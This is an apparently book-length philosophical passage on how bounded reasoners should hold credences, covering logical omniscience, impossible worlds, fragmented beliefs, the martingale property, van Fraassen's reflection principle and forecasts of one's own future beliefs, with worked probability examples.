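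That reply doesn't help Watson, who has good reason to care about his question and must answer it by noon. His excuse is that the proof is long. Dogramaci's other argument covers this case. He argues that a rule like "calculate faster" describes an ideally fast calculator, not an ideally rational person. Dogramaci admits that he can't derive this from anything more basic, and someone who shares Christensen's intuition may not be persuaded.

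A more modest defence is that every science idealises. Yap (2014), in *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, compares logically omniscient agents to the frictionless planes of physics, which are unsuitable for studying some phenomena and appropriate for others. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had already doubted such defences in 1991, because a logically omniscient agent has no use for deductive reasoning, so the idealisation distorts every situation in which someone reasons. Yap's comparison allows for this, since a frictionless plane is unsuitable for studying friction. But the idealised model is then no use for predicting what Watson will come to believe by thinking.

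Imitating an ideal reasoner can also lead a finite reasoner to act badly. Dantas points out in *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief* that a reasoner with unlimited speed could solve any problem whose answers it can check by guessing at random until a guess passes. A finite reasoner who tried this on Cherniak's truth table could guess for the age of the universe without success. Imitation is more dangerous in Watson's case, where the ideal Watson ignores the note and answers at once with complete confidence. The real Watson would have an even chance of being blown up if he did the same.

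Someone who wants to know what Watson should believe before he reads the note still needs another rule, even if the ideal is defensible as a standard for judging beliefs rather than as advice.

### Answering only for the logic one knows

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed holding people only to the logical facts they know. As Skipper and Bjerring explain in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, he replaced logical possibility with "personal" possibility. A claim is personally possible for someone if she doesn't know that it is false. She is required to be at least as confident of B as of A only if she knows that A is not true while B is false.

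Watson doesn't know that either answer is wrong, so he may give "yes" any credence. He does know that exactly one answer is right, so his credences in the two must add up to 1. He also knows that the note is right and that he will believe it. Given what he knows, "The answer is yes" and "I am about to become certain that the answer is yes" are either both true or both false, so he must give them the same credence. If he has credence 1/2 in "yes", the rule therefore requires him to have credence 1/2 that he will soon be certain of it.

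But it requires very little else. Nobody has to know any particular piece of logic, so a man who has never noticed that "sunny and windy" implies "sunny" can give the two claims any credences he likes. Hacking hoped that betting would still push people to reason well. He imagined a bookie who knows no more logic than the customer, unlike the earlier bookie who had computed the digit of pi. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that if a customer is unaware of an incoherence, such a bookie is unaware of it too, so the customer counts as rational however glaring the incoherence is.

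Dogramaci amends the rule so that it depends on what a person is in a position to know, if she is considering the matter or ought to be. Otherwise, he says, she could escape a requirement by refusing to believe something. On his reading, anyone is in a position to know simple steps, but a person needs a proof to be in a position to know a remote theorem. The man with the weather therefore violates the amended rule, and Watson does not. The rule depends on the phrase "in a position to know", which Dogramaci does not define.

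### Learning what a theory implies

In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed treating logical facts as things a person can learn. As Skipper and Bjerring describe his proposal, a person has credences only in the sentences that matter to her current problem, including sentences like "H implies E". Garber treats such a sentence as a unit with no internal structure, like "it is raining", so she can give it any credence and later condition on it. He was thinking of cases in which scientists already knew the evidence when someone showed that a theory implied it, as Einstein did with the orbit of Mercury.

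This helps the Bayesian whose third theory, in which she had credence 0.2, had equations that take a year to solve. Her other two theories contributed 0.57 to her credence in the event E. Suppose she now gives credence 1/2 to "the third theory implies E", and otherwise expects it to imply that E won't happen. She regards this as independent of which theory is true. Her credence in E is then

0.57 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.67.

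If E happens, her credence in the third theory drops from 0.2 to 0.1/0.67, or about 0.15. A year later she solves the equations. If the theory implies E, her credence in it rises to 0.26, and if not, her credence falls to 0. She can work all this out in advance, just as Anna could before tossing her coin. The calculation requires her to be certain that if a theory is true and implies E, then E is true. Garber had to add this as a separate assumption because sentences without internal structure have no logical connections of their own.

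Eells objected that Garber had only made the omniscience smaller. The language still contains "and", "or" and "not", and a person must be certain of every tautology that one can build with them. Elga and Rayo give an example that shows how quickly this becomes unrealistic. In a second plot, one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet on this sentence, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

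((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W)).

The part before the middle "and" is true only if it is sunny, and the rest is true only if it is windy and not sunny. The sentence is therefore a contradiction, so on Garber's account Watson has credence 0 in it from the start. One could treat the whole sentence as a single unit, but then nothing would connect it to the sun and the wind.

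Garber's account likewise has different implications for the note depending on how one writes down Moriarty's problem. If it is a puzzle about "and", "or" and "not", the account treats Watson as already knowing the answer, so he has no reason to look. If it asks whether some axioms imply a theorem, he can have credence 1/2 in "the axioms imply it" and condition on what he reads. Skipper and Bjerring think this puts the limit in the wrong place, because people lack the time and memory to reason with the vocabulary they already have.

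### Impossible worlds and the dilemma of competence

Hintikka, whose possible-worlds model makes everyone logically omniscient, proposed a remedy in 1975. He added impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic but look possible to the reasoner. In the version for credences, a person's credence in a claim is the total weight of all the worlds, possible or impossible, in which it is true. Watson can put half his weight on worlds in which the answer is yes and half on worlds in which it is no, even though all the worlds in which it is no are impossible. When he reads the note, he discards the worlds that don't fit it. He can foresee doing this, so his forecast of his later credence also makes sense.

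How well this works depends on which laws of logic an impossible world may break. Some logicians require impossible worlds to obey a weaker logic, such as intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" as a law. The reasoner is then omniscient about the weaker logic. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, object that a computer program searching for proofs in ordinary logic falls short of omniscience because its computing power is limited, and that describing it as omniscient in some other logic leaves out that limit.

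Other logicians count any set of sentences as a world. This removes the requirement of logical omniscience entirely, but also any requirement of logical competence. Watson could assign all his credence to a world in which it is sunny and windy but not sunny.

Robert Williams's more recent proposal replaces logical possibility with what might be true from a person's own point of view, and it faces a similar complaint. Dogramaci imagines someone with credence 1/2 in rain tomorrow, 1/2 in snow, and 3/4 in rain or snow. If she had ruled out having both, her credence in rain or snow should have been 1. But a defender of the proposal can always say that she must think it might both rain and snow, and Dogramaci suspects that this kind of reply could excuse any credences. Williams hopes to find independent limits on what might be true for a person.

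It is tempting to look for something in between, a rule that people must respect obvious entailments and need not respect the others. Elga and Rayo show that no such rule exists for a single set of credences. Take a proof, and write it as a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. Anyone who respects every step has

P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

so she is at least as confident of the last sentence as of the first. But most hard theorems have proofs made of obvious steps. If she is certain of the axioms, she must be certain of the theorem.

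The same problem arises for impossible worlds. If a world contains everything that follows trivially from what it contains, it contains everything that follows at all. The problem even affects Hacking's rule, although he refused to assume that people know whatever follows from what they know. If Watson knows each step of a long proof separately, perhaps from reading its pages in different years, the rule doesn't let his credence fall at any step. His credence in the conclusion must then be at least as high as his credence in the premise, even if he has never connected the steps.

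The argument depends on respecting each step exactly. If credence could fall by 0.01 at each step, a proof of a hundred steps would put no limit on one's credence in the theorem. But the same tolerance would allow a credence of 0.50 in "sunny and windy" and 0.49 in "sunny", the kind of mistake that a rule about obvious entailments should exclude.

### Rules about what to do next

Skipper and Bjerring accept the collapse and keep the lawless worlds. They judge a reasoner's competence by what she can do next, rather than by the credences she already has. Their model has a fixed set of inference rules and a maximum number of steps, n, that she can take. They prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps and her credence in A is x, she can reason her way to a credence in B of at least x, though she may not have done so yet. The chain argument fails here because if B is n steps from A and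 C is n steps from B, C may be 2n steps from A and so out of reach.

So Watson can have credence 1/2 in each answer and still be logically competent, because the proof is much longer than the few steps he can manage before noon.

The model describes less well what a reasoner would believe if he had time to reason. Reasoning adds sentences to worlds. For example, a world that contains "if it is raining, the streets are wet" and "the streets are not wet" can gain "it is not raining". The world keeps its existing sentences and its weight, so reasoning can raise a credence but never lower one.

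Suppose Watson did prove that the answer is yes. Every impossible world would gain "yes", and his credence in "yes" would rise from 1/2 to 1. But half the weight would still be on worlds that contain "no", so his credence in "no" would stay at 1/2. Reading the note would have served him better, because he would then have discarded those worlds. And if he used the model to forecast his credences, he would expect thinking never to reduce his confidence in anything. The model could be repaired by having him discard a world once he finds a contradiction in it. In their paper on plain belief, Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open how an agent should react to finding that its beliefs contradict each other.

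Franz Berto and Mark Jago raise a different objection, that the model describes which inferences agents can make and not which they should make. Skipper and Bjerring answer that no formal theory should prescribe which inferences people make, any more than which evidence they collect. Someone who made every inference within her reach would fill her mind with trivialities. That seems right about most inferences, but it means the model gives no grounds for criticizing someone who still thinks "sunny and windy" more likely than "sunny" while looking at both sentences.

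Dogramaci's solution adds rules for reasoning to the amended version of Hacking's rule. If a person is considering A and B, can know that A is true only if B is, and is less confident of B than of A, then she must use that knowledge to raise her credence in B or lower her credence in A. Reasoning can therefore reduce confidence, as it does in ordinary life. The rules apply to one step of reasoning at a time. Watson has none of the intermediate steps before noon, so he isn't required to know the answer. If he had a free afternoon, each line he proved would put him in a position to know the next.

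These rules constrain how credences change but not where they start. They permit Watson to have a credence of either 1/2 or 1/100 in "yes" before he reads the note. Dogramaci says he would like principles for when a credence is impermissible, but finds them hard to state.

### Beliefs in fragments

Elga and Rayo give up the assumption that a person has only one set of credences. They imagine two people doing a crossword who each need a six-letter English word ending in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one of them thinks of it. The other has that information available when she writes an essay, or when someone asks her whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but not when she tries to fill in the blanks.

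Elga and Rayo represent a person by a table. Each row pairs a kind of situation with a coherent set of credences, and she should act on the row for the situation she is in. A coherent row need not make her logically omniscient, because they describe logical ignorance as ignorance about sentences. There are possible worlds in which people use the word "and" differently, so that "S and W" is true and "S" is not, and a coherent row can give such worlds some weight. Competence requires only that a row exclude them for the sentences the person is attending to at the time. Watson must see that "S and W" requires "S" when he has both in mind, but he never has all the steps of a long proof in mind at once.

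Thinking, on this account, means turning one's attention to new sentences and conditioning on what one notices. In the bet on the sun and the wind, a ticket costs £5 and pays £100 if the long sentence is true. Elga and Rayo's simplest model treats each sentence as if a fair coin toss had settled it, so Watson's credence starts at 1/2 when he has only the whole sentence in mind. If he made a snap decision, he would buy the ticket, with an expected gain of £45. Instead he attends to "S" and "not W", then to "(S and not W) or S", and so on through the parts. After each step, he updates every row of his table on what he has noticed. Eventually every row gives the long sentence credence 0, and he declines the bet.

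His decision to think was itself a choice, and its value can be calculated. Suppose he was sure that thinking would settle the matter, and thought it equally likely that he would find the sentence true and gain £95 or find it false and keep his money. Thinking first was then worth £47.50 on average, £2.50 more than buying at once. The calculation requires credences about what he will believe after thinking, and a coherent row can supply them because it represents thinking as a kind of experiment. The note is a simpler case. In his row, "yes" has a credence of about 1/2, and reading will settle the question, so he reads. None of the other accounts handles both of Moriarty's plots as naturally.

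Part of the dilemma remains within each row. Dogramaci pointed out to Elga and Rayo that their rule requires a poker player considering whether the next card will be an ace or a heart to give "ace or heart" a credence of exactly 4/52 + 13/52 − 1/52, or 16/52. Many sensible players would need a moment to work that out. Elga and Rayo agree that the rule is too demanding, and they expect that any accurate account of what people find obvious would be too messy to state concisely. They also face the objection, raised by Schwarz's chess blunder, that not all logical ignorance seems to be about words. They answer that a belief depends on the whole table, so Frege could be wrong about mathematics itself even if the uncertainty in every row of his table was only about sentences.

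The table also makes it harder to say what a person expects to believe. While the second solver stares at the blanks, she may think she is unlikely to find a word. If someone mentioned "dreamt", she would be sure there was one. Each forecast is coherent in its own row, and she has no further set of credences she could use to decide between them.

To decide whether to attend to "S and not W", Watson needs a credence about what he will notice when he does. But he can't consult that credence without thinking of the sentence, and then he is already attending to it. Elga and Rayo therefore say that the table is a theorist's description of Watson, and that he does not calculate with its numbers himself.

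## What coherence requires of beliefs about one's own future beliefs

Watson must think of a sentence before consulting a forecast about it. An ideal reasoner doesn't have this problem, because all its credences are available at once. It can still be unsure what it will believe tomorrow, since it doesn't know what it will observe. But if it is coherent and changes its credences only by conditioning on new evidence, its credence in a sentence today must equal the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

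### The average of future credences

Before Anna tossed the coin from the box, her credence that it had two heads was 1/2. She had credence 3/4 that she would see heads, which would take her to 2/3, and credence 1/4 that she would see tails, which would take her to 0. If we weight each future credence by how likely she thought it was, the average is

3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2,

which is the credence she already had.

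The same thing happens whatever the numbers. Let A be any claim, and let E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ be the things she might learn, exactly one of which is true. If A is true, it is true together with exactly one of these, so

P(A) = P(A and E₁) + P(A and E₂) + … + P(A and Eₙ).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and E₁) equals P(E₁) × P(A | E₁), and likewise for the others. Therefore

P(A) = P(E₁)P(A | E₁) + P(E₂)P(A | E₂) + … + P(Eₙ)P(A | Eₙ).

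Suppose a reasoner will learn exactly one of E₁, …, Eₙ tomorrow. By the law of total probability, her credence in A today equals the average of her conditional credences P(A | Eᵢ), weighted by P(Eᵢ). These are all credences she has today. If she updates by conditioning, her credence in A after learning Eᵢ will be P(A | Eᵢ), so the average is also the expected value of her credence tomorrow. This is called the martingale property of credences, because a martingale is a quantity whose present value always equals its expected future value.

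The property also holds over several steps. If Anna plans to toss the coin twice, two heads would raise her probability to 4/5 and any tail would lower it to 0. Beforehand, she gives two heads a probability of 5/8, and 5/8 × 4/5 is again 1/2.

Anna can still predict whether her credence will probably go up or down. She is 75% sure that her first toss will raise it. The likely rise is small (1/6) and the unlikely fall is large (1/2), so the expected change is zero. Carlsmith makes the same point with a more extreme case in an essay on how worry about AI should change over time. Someone who is 99% sure that Trump won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise and 1% sure that it will fall to 0.

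Evidence is still useful when beliefs have this property. If Anna's coin has two heads, one toss is certain to raise her probability that it does to 2/3. If the coin is fair, her probability will move to 2/3 or 0 with equal chances, which averages 1/3. Someone who knew which coin she held could therefore predict which way her probability would move on average. Anna doesn't know, so she has to average over both coins, and the average of 2/3 and 1/3 is 1/2.

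### Why a correct average can be a wrong forecast

A doctor has credence 0.3 that a patient has an infection, and orders a test that is never wrong. After the test, her credence will be 1 or 0. Her expected future credence is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, as the martingale property requires. But if she gives 0.3 as a point forecast of her credence after the test, she is certain to be wrong.

She can also calculate how wrong she expects to be. With probability 0.3 she will miss by 0.7, and with probability 0.7 she will miss by 0.3. The expected value of the squared miss is

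0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

A forecast of f has an expected squared miss of 0.21 + (f − 0.3)², so 0.3 is the best point forecast by this measure. A forecast of 0 would be exactly right 70% of the time, but its expected squared miss is 0.30. Which forecast is better depends on whether one wants to be exactly right as often as possible or to avoid large misses.

If a reasoner has credence p in a claim and is about to see a decisive test of it, the expected squared difference between her current and later credence is p(1 − p). Weaker evidence makes it smaller. For Anna, it is 1/12 with a single toss, and would be 1/4 if someone showed her both sides of the coin.

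If the evidence is certain to change an ideal reasoner's credence, a forecast that the credence will stay the same must be wrong, though a forecast of some other value may be right. If the evidence might not change the credence, a forecast that it will stay the same may be right too. If the reasoner is certain what its later credence will be, that value must be its present credence, because its present credence must equal the probability-weighted average of its possible later credences, and here there is only one. These limits apply to forecasts of a single value, and a reasoner can instead list the possible later credences with a probability for each. Anna's list, which gave 2/3 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, was correct given what she knew about the box.

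### How likely a large rise can be

The martingale property also limits how confident a reasoner can be that its credence will rise a long way. If its credence in A is now p, the chance that this credence ever reaches k times p is at most 1/k.

To see why, let q be the probability that the credence reaches kp at some time. Given the evidence the reasoner has when that first happens, whenever that is, A has a probability of at least kp. The probability that the credence reaches kp and A is true is therefore at least q × kp. This can't be more than the probability of A, which is p. So q × kp ≤ p, and q ≤ 1/k. Jean Ville proved a general form of this result in 1939.

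Carlsmith applies the bound to people who think AI is unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone whose credence is 1% should think there is at most a 50% chance that it will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Someone whose credence is 0.00002%, a figure Carlsmith takes from the philosopher David Thorstad, should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach even 0.2%.

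People can use the bound to check their own credences. If a person with a credence of 1% thinks there is a 30% chance that her credence will one day be 10%, she violates the bound. To keep that forecast, she must raise her present credence to at least 3%.

The bound on how likely a credence is to rise by a given factor does not apply to falls by the same factor. A reasoner with a credence of 10% can be 60% sure that it is about to fall to 5%, provided it expects a rise to 17.5% otherwise, because 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 10%. Falls can be limited by applying the bound to the claim's negation. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe has a credence of 0.01% in avoiding it. If she dropped to 99%, that credence would rise a hundredfold to 1%, so she should give at most a 1% chance to this ever happening.

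### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about each possible future credence, and not just their average. The reflection principle says that one's present credence in a claim, given that one's future credence in it will be x, should be x:

P(A | P′(A) = x) = x,

where P is one's credence now and P′ one's credence at some later time. A person who follows the principle treats her later self as an expert.

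An ideal reasoner follows it automatically. Its present credence in A, conditional on each piece of evidence that would bring that credence to x, is already x, because it updates by conditioning. So its credence in A is also x conditional on one of those pieces of evidence being true.

Reflection implies the martingale property, since averaging over the values of x gives the expected future credence. The converse fails for a single claim. Suppose Clara's credence in rain is 0.5, and she thinks that looking at a barometer tomorrow is equally likely to move it to 0.8 or 0.2. Her present credence equals her expected future credence, so it satisfies the martingale property. But she also thinks she reads barometers backwards, so that the probability of rain is 0.2 if she ends up at 0.8, and 0.8 if she ends up at 0.2. Her present credences are coherent, but they violate reflection.

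The conflict reappears for the claim that it will rain and that tomorrow Clara will have credence 0.8 in rain. Her present credence in this claim is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If she will know her own credences tomorrow, her credence in the claim will then be 0.8 if her credence in rain is 0.8, and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of her future credence in the claim is 0.4. For a reasoner that will know its own credences, having the martingale property for every claim, including claims about those credences, guarantees reflection.

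Van Fraassen (1995) derives the principle similarly in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*. He considers a quantity equivalent to a bet on A at price x that is called off unless one's later credence in A is x. Whatever one believes later, one will think the bet fair, so one should think it fair now.

### Betting against someone who expects to be misled

Van Fraassen's original argument was a Dutch book spread over two days, known as a Dutch strategy. Suppose Ben has credence 0.5 that a publisher will take his novel. He is having dinner with friends tonight and thinks there is an even chance that they will flatter him. If they do, he will wake up tomorrow with a credence of 0.8, but he knows that their flattery has no bearing on what publishers do. So his present credence that a publisher will take the novel, given that he will be at 0.8 tomorrow, is 0.5, while Reflection requires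 it to be 0.8.

A bookie can exploit the difference with a recipe from Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009). Today he pays Ben $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if a publisher takes the novel, and they agree to cancel the sale unless Ben's credence tomorrow is 0.8. He also bets Ben $1.50, at even odds, that it won't be 0.8. If it is, the bookie sells Ben an identical ticket tomorrow for $8.

| What happens | Ticket bought today | Side bet | Ticket sold tomorrow | Bookie's profit |
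|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.8, novel accepted | +$5 | −$1.50 | −$2 | $1.50 |
| Credence 0.8, novel rejected | −$5 | −$1.50 | +$8 | $1.50 |
| Credence not 0.8 | $0 | +$1.50 | $0 | $1.50 |

Ben thinks each bet is fair when he makes it, and the bookie knows nothing that Ben doesn't. David Lewis had already used bets of the same form to argue that people should update by conditioning. His bets had "Ben learns E" in place of "Ben's credence is 0.8".

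Christensen (1991) objects that such a loss reveals only a disagreement between a person's beliefs on two days, which is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Skyrms (1993) replies that coherence here is a property of a whole strategy for updating, not of a pair of beliefs. Briggs also thinks that a person's earlier and later selves should fit together better than two strangers, since otherwise the person could hardly make plans.

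Briggs still rejects the argument for reflection, because it treats self-doubt as incoherence. Someone who believes both A and "not A" is incoherent. If she only believes that she has both beliefs, she must be wrong about something, but she is coherent and may have good evidence for thinking so. Ben's suspicion that he will become more confident without good reason can likewise be reasonable.

To separate the two, Briggs holds a person's bets fixed and asks how they would turn out in other possible cases, including cases where her credences are different. If Ben's friends don't flatter him, he makes only today's two bets and loses $1.50. If his credence had risen and the publishers had rejected him, the same two bets would have made him $6.50. Carol's bets on X and Y lost in every possible case, so they did reveal incoherence.

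Failing to condition is also incoherent by this test, but only because Briggs adopts Lewis's assumption that people can't mistake their evidence, and so leaves out cases in which the evidence is different. A defender of the original argument could ask why the test should hold evidence fixed but let credences vary.

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on bets. He describes a weather forecaster, Piero, who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. Piero's own manual for handling overnight data implies that he will announce less than 20% the next morning, whatever the data are. We can see that something is wrong with his evening forecast without considering bets. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. This version also applies to people whose opinions are too vague for a single number.

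The example is convincing because Piero wrote the manual and stands by it. Ben doesn't stand by what flattery does to him.

### Forgetting and drugs

The best-known counterexamples involve people who, like Ben, have reason to distrust their later selves. Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it tonight, reflection and the martingale property both require you to have credence 0.99 now that you can fly, which is absurd. The 1/k bound also fails, since you are certain that your tiny credence is about to become very large.

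William Talbott's counterexample, also from 1991, relies on ordinary forgetting instead of a drug. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. A year from now you will have forgotten this meal and will remember only that you used to have spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. Reflection therefore requires your credence to be 0.1 now, even though you can see the spaghetti in front of you.

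In 2003, Frank Arntzenius described a stranger case, in which nobody forgets anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-la through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. You go through the mountains, and on the way you are certain of your route. When you arrive, you will remember the mountains, but you would have the same memories if you had come by sea, so your credence that you came through the mountains will drop to 1/2. You can foresee this drop, but you have no reason to lower your credence before it happens.

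Van Fraassen defends the principle without amending it. He says that when you have forgotten what you ate a year ago, you should have a definite opinion about how often you ate something, but a completely vague one about any particular day. A completely vague opinion covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't conflict with your certainty now. This seems a serious drawback. Someone who knows that she had spaghetti one night in ten has a good reason to bet against spaghetti at even odds on a night she can't recall, but van Fraassen's advice would leave her with no opinion about the bet.

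His reply about drugs distinguishes changes of mind you can control from those you can't. If you can control a change, you should say that you will change your mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism and that she will have the deficiency for the next five years. She should take care not to confuse a growing sympathy for materialism with a considered opinion. If the effect is too strong for her to resist, then what she says under its influence is no more her opinion than words planted in her by a hypnotist.

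The first half of the dilemma doesn't help with forecasting, because a promise to resist is different from a prediction that one will succeed. The second half fits extreme cases but is less convincing in ordinary ones. Van Fraassen himself mentions fatigue, infatuation, and a man who speaks confidently of driving home after a bottle or two of wine. The man seems to really believe he can drive, and he may act on that belief.

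### Limiting the principle

Briggs's qualified reflection principle requires reflection only of people who are certain that they will condition on whatever they learn and that whatever they learn will be true. Given some further idealisations, such as perfect knowledge of one's own credences, the principle follows from the axioms of probability. The proof groups the evidence in the same way as the proof for the ideal reasoner.

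These conditions correctly exclude the exceptions. The spaghetti eater and the traveller to Shangri-la fail the first condition, because their future credences won't come from conditioning on their total evidence. The person who takes LSQ fails the first condition if the drug acts directly on her judgement, and the second if it works by making her believe something false, such as that God has told her she can fly.

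Hardly anyone is completely certain of meeting both conditions, so Briggs adds a formula for everyone else:

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which a person expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support. An example from Patrick Maher shows how it works. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain he is right in either case. If he says heads, the probability of heads is really 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, because half of his guesses are right too. So r is 1 and D is 0.05, and given that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.95. For LSQ, if the drug's effect has no bearing on whether you can fly, D cancels the whole increase, and your credence stays where it is.

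As Briggs says, this formula is just a consequence of the probability axioms, like Bayes' theorem. It holds for any coherent person because of how it defines D, so it can't by itself show that anyone's trust in her future self is misplaced. But someone who can say how a later opinion is likely to go wrong can use the formula to calculate how far to trust that opinion.

A reasoner can also follow reflection without expecting to judge every piece of evidence correctly, provided the expected errors cancel out. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe" who sometimes misjudges his evidence but expects to overrate it as much as he underrates it. Briggs regards this cancellation as something of a lucky coincidence, since it depends on Joe's not knowing which way he will err.

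Reflection does apply to one of the supposed counterexamples. Luc Bovens imagines a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Bovens's intuition is that she should stand by the hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs disagrees, provided the scientist expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Briggs seems right, because the scientist already knows how often such discoveries fail, and that is evidence about her own.

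Later work still treats reflection as limited in range. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads van Fraassen's version as a principle about learning and other favourable changes of belief, and amends it to make it more general.

### What the derivation assumes

The counterexamples all involve memory loss, impaired judgement or false evidence, any of which could affect an ideal reasoner that knows every logical truth. Other assumptions behind the martingale property are harder for a bounded reasoner to meet, because they require it to have finished reasoning.

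| Assumption | Does it need logical omniscience? |
|---|---|
| The reasoner's present credences are coherent. | Yes, if they must be coherent about everything. A single forecast needs coherence only among A, the possible evidence and their combinations. |
| It can list everything it might learn, and exactly one item on the list is true. | In part. It has to see that the items exclude each other and that none is missing. |
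| It knows what its credence in A is, given each item. | Yes, in general. It must have worked out what each item implies about A. |
| Its credences change only when it conditions on evidence. | Yes. Otherwise, further thinking could change them too. |
| It won't forget anything, and nothing will distort its judgement. | No. |
| Whatever it learns will be true. | No. |
| It is certain today that it will update in this way on true evidence. | No, beyond what the other rows require. |

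A reasoner may need to know very little to make a single coherent forecast of its own future credence. Before Watson reads Moriarty's note, his expected future credence in "yes" is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, which equals his present credence. To make this forecast, he only needs to see that the note gives exactly one of the two answers and that the answer it gives is right.

The mathematician thinking about twin primes can't write such a list, because she doesn't know what theorems people will prove or what each would imply about the conjecture. An ideal reasoner's example doesn't help her either, because if the axioms settle the conjecture, the ideal reasoner's credence in it is already 1 or 0, and the martingale property holds because that credence never changes.

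## How a bounded reasoner's forecasts of its own beliefs go wrong

Although the mathematician can't list the theorems she might learn, she can still guess what her credence in the twin prime conjecture will be in ten years. There is a short argument that any such guess will be wrong:

1. She has not drawn all the consequences of what she already believes.
2. Some of the consequences she has not drawn bear on her credences.
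3. She will draw some of these later.
4. She cannot know which way they point without drawing them.
5. Therefore her forecast of her later credences will be wrong.

The first premise is true of every bounded reasoner. The second is true of anyone with a credence between 0 and 1 in a statement that her axioms prove or refute, because she has not drawn that consequence. The third premise is itself a forecast and may turn out to be wrong. For example, if she gives up mathematics tomorrow and never hears of twin primes again, her credence may well stay the same.

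The fourth premise is true if "know" means "be certain". But she can still have a high credence about which way the consequences point. Suppose she has credence 0.9 in another conjecture, about all the whole numbers, and her computer will spend the night checking a billion new cases. She thinks that if the conjecture is false, the computer has an even chance of finding a counterexample tonight. The probability that it finds one is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it finds none, her credence should rise to 0.9/0.95, or about 0.947. So before the computer starts, she can make a point forecast of 0.947 and be 95% sure that it is right.

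All four premises hold in this case, but her forecast will probably be right, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A similar conclusion does hold for more detailed forecasts.

### A hundred digits of pi

The bookie's customer had credence 1/10 that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Suppose she will compute the digit tonight, so tomorrow her credence will be 1 if it is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. If she forecasts that her credence will be 0, she has a 90% chance, by her own estimate, of being exactly right.

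Now suppose she makes the same forecast for a hundred digits in different places. She knows of no connection between them, so she treats them as independent. The probability that all her forecasts come true is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000. Each forecast is a good bet, but she should expect about ten of them to be wrong. No other list would do better. If she changed one of her forecasts from 0 to 1, the whole list would be nine times less likely to be right. Someone who had made these forecasts for the first hundred decimals of pi would have been wrong about eight of them, starting with the thirteenth.

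The strong claim is therefore very probably true of a long, detailed forecast, although nothing makes it impossible for such a forecast to be right. A forecast can be bound to fail if it concerns a claim that depends on the reasoner's own credence, but the digits of pi don't depend on anyone's beliefs. Similarly, an author can stand by every sentence of a long book and still expect it to contain a mistake, which philosophers call the preface paradox.

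The calculation also depends on the forecasts being independent. Suppose the mathematician has credence 0.9 in a conjecture, knows that a hundred other statements are equivalent to it, and expects someone to settle it soon. If she forecasts that her credence in all hundred will be 1, she has a 90% chance of being right about the whole list, because the forecasts will all be right or all be wrong. Less detailed forecasts are also more likely to be right. The customer can be about 94% sure that between 5 and 15 of her hundred digits will be 7s, although she can't say which.

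Most thinking leaves a credence somewhere between 0 and 1, so whether a forecast of that credence is wrong depends on how much error is allowed. Kwa, in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, considers a credence that moves up or down by one percentage point at each step until it reaches 0 or 100%. If a credence starts at p, has the martingale property and eventually reaches certainty, the squares of its moves add up to p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. Each step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so reaching certainty takes 2,500 steps on average. Spread evenly over ten years, that is almost five steps a week.

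After a hundred such steps, the credence has about an 8% chance of being back at exactly 50% and about a 73% chance of being within ten points of it. A point forecast of 50% would therefore usually be wrong, but fairly close.

Real credences needn't move in equal steps. One critic in the discussion of Kwa's post imagines someone whose credence in a catastrophe is 50%, because she thinks it is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years or else won't happen at all. If nothing warns her beforehand, her credence falls by about a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week and jumps to 100% if the catastrophe happens. She could forecast her next credence very accurately in almost any week, but if the catastrophe happened, her forecast would be wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

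### Credences that should already have moved

The customer will get some digits wrong, but her credence of 1/10 already allows for that. A reasoner can also make a different error by failing to take into account what she expects to conclude later. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a claim and will finish working through an argument tomorrow. She thinks the argument is equally likely to raise her credence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5, which averages to 0.7. If she trusts her later judgement, the martingale property requires her credence to be 0.7 now, so her present credence is biased downward by 0.1.

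Correcting the bias improves her point forecast only a little. Her expected squared error is (0.3² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.05 with a forecast of 0.6, and 0.04 with a forecast of 0.7. The bias accounts for a fifth of that error, and she can't remove the rest without finishing the argument.

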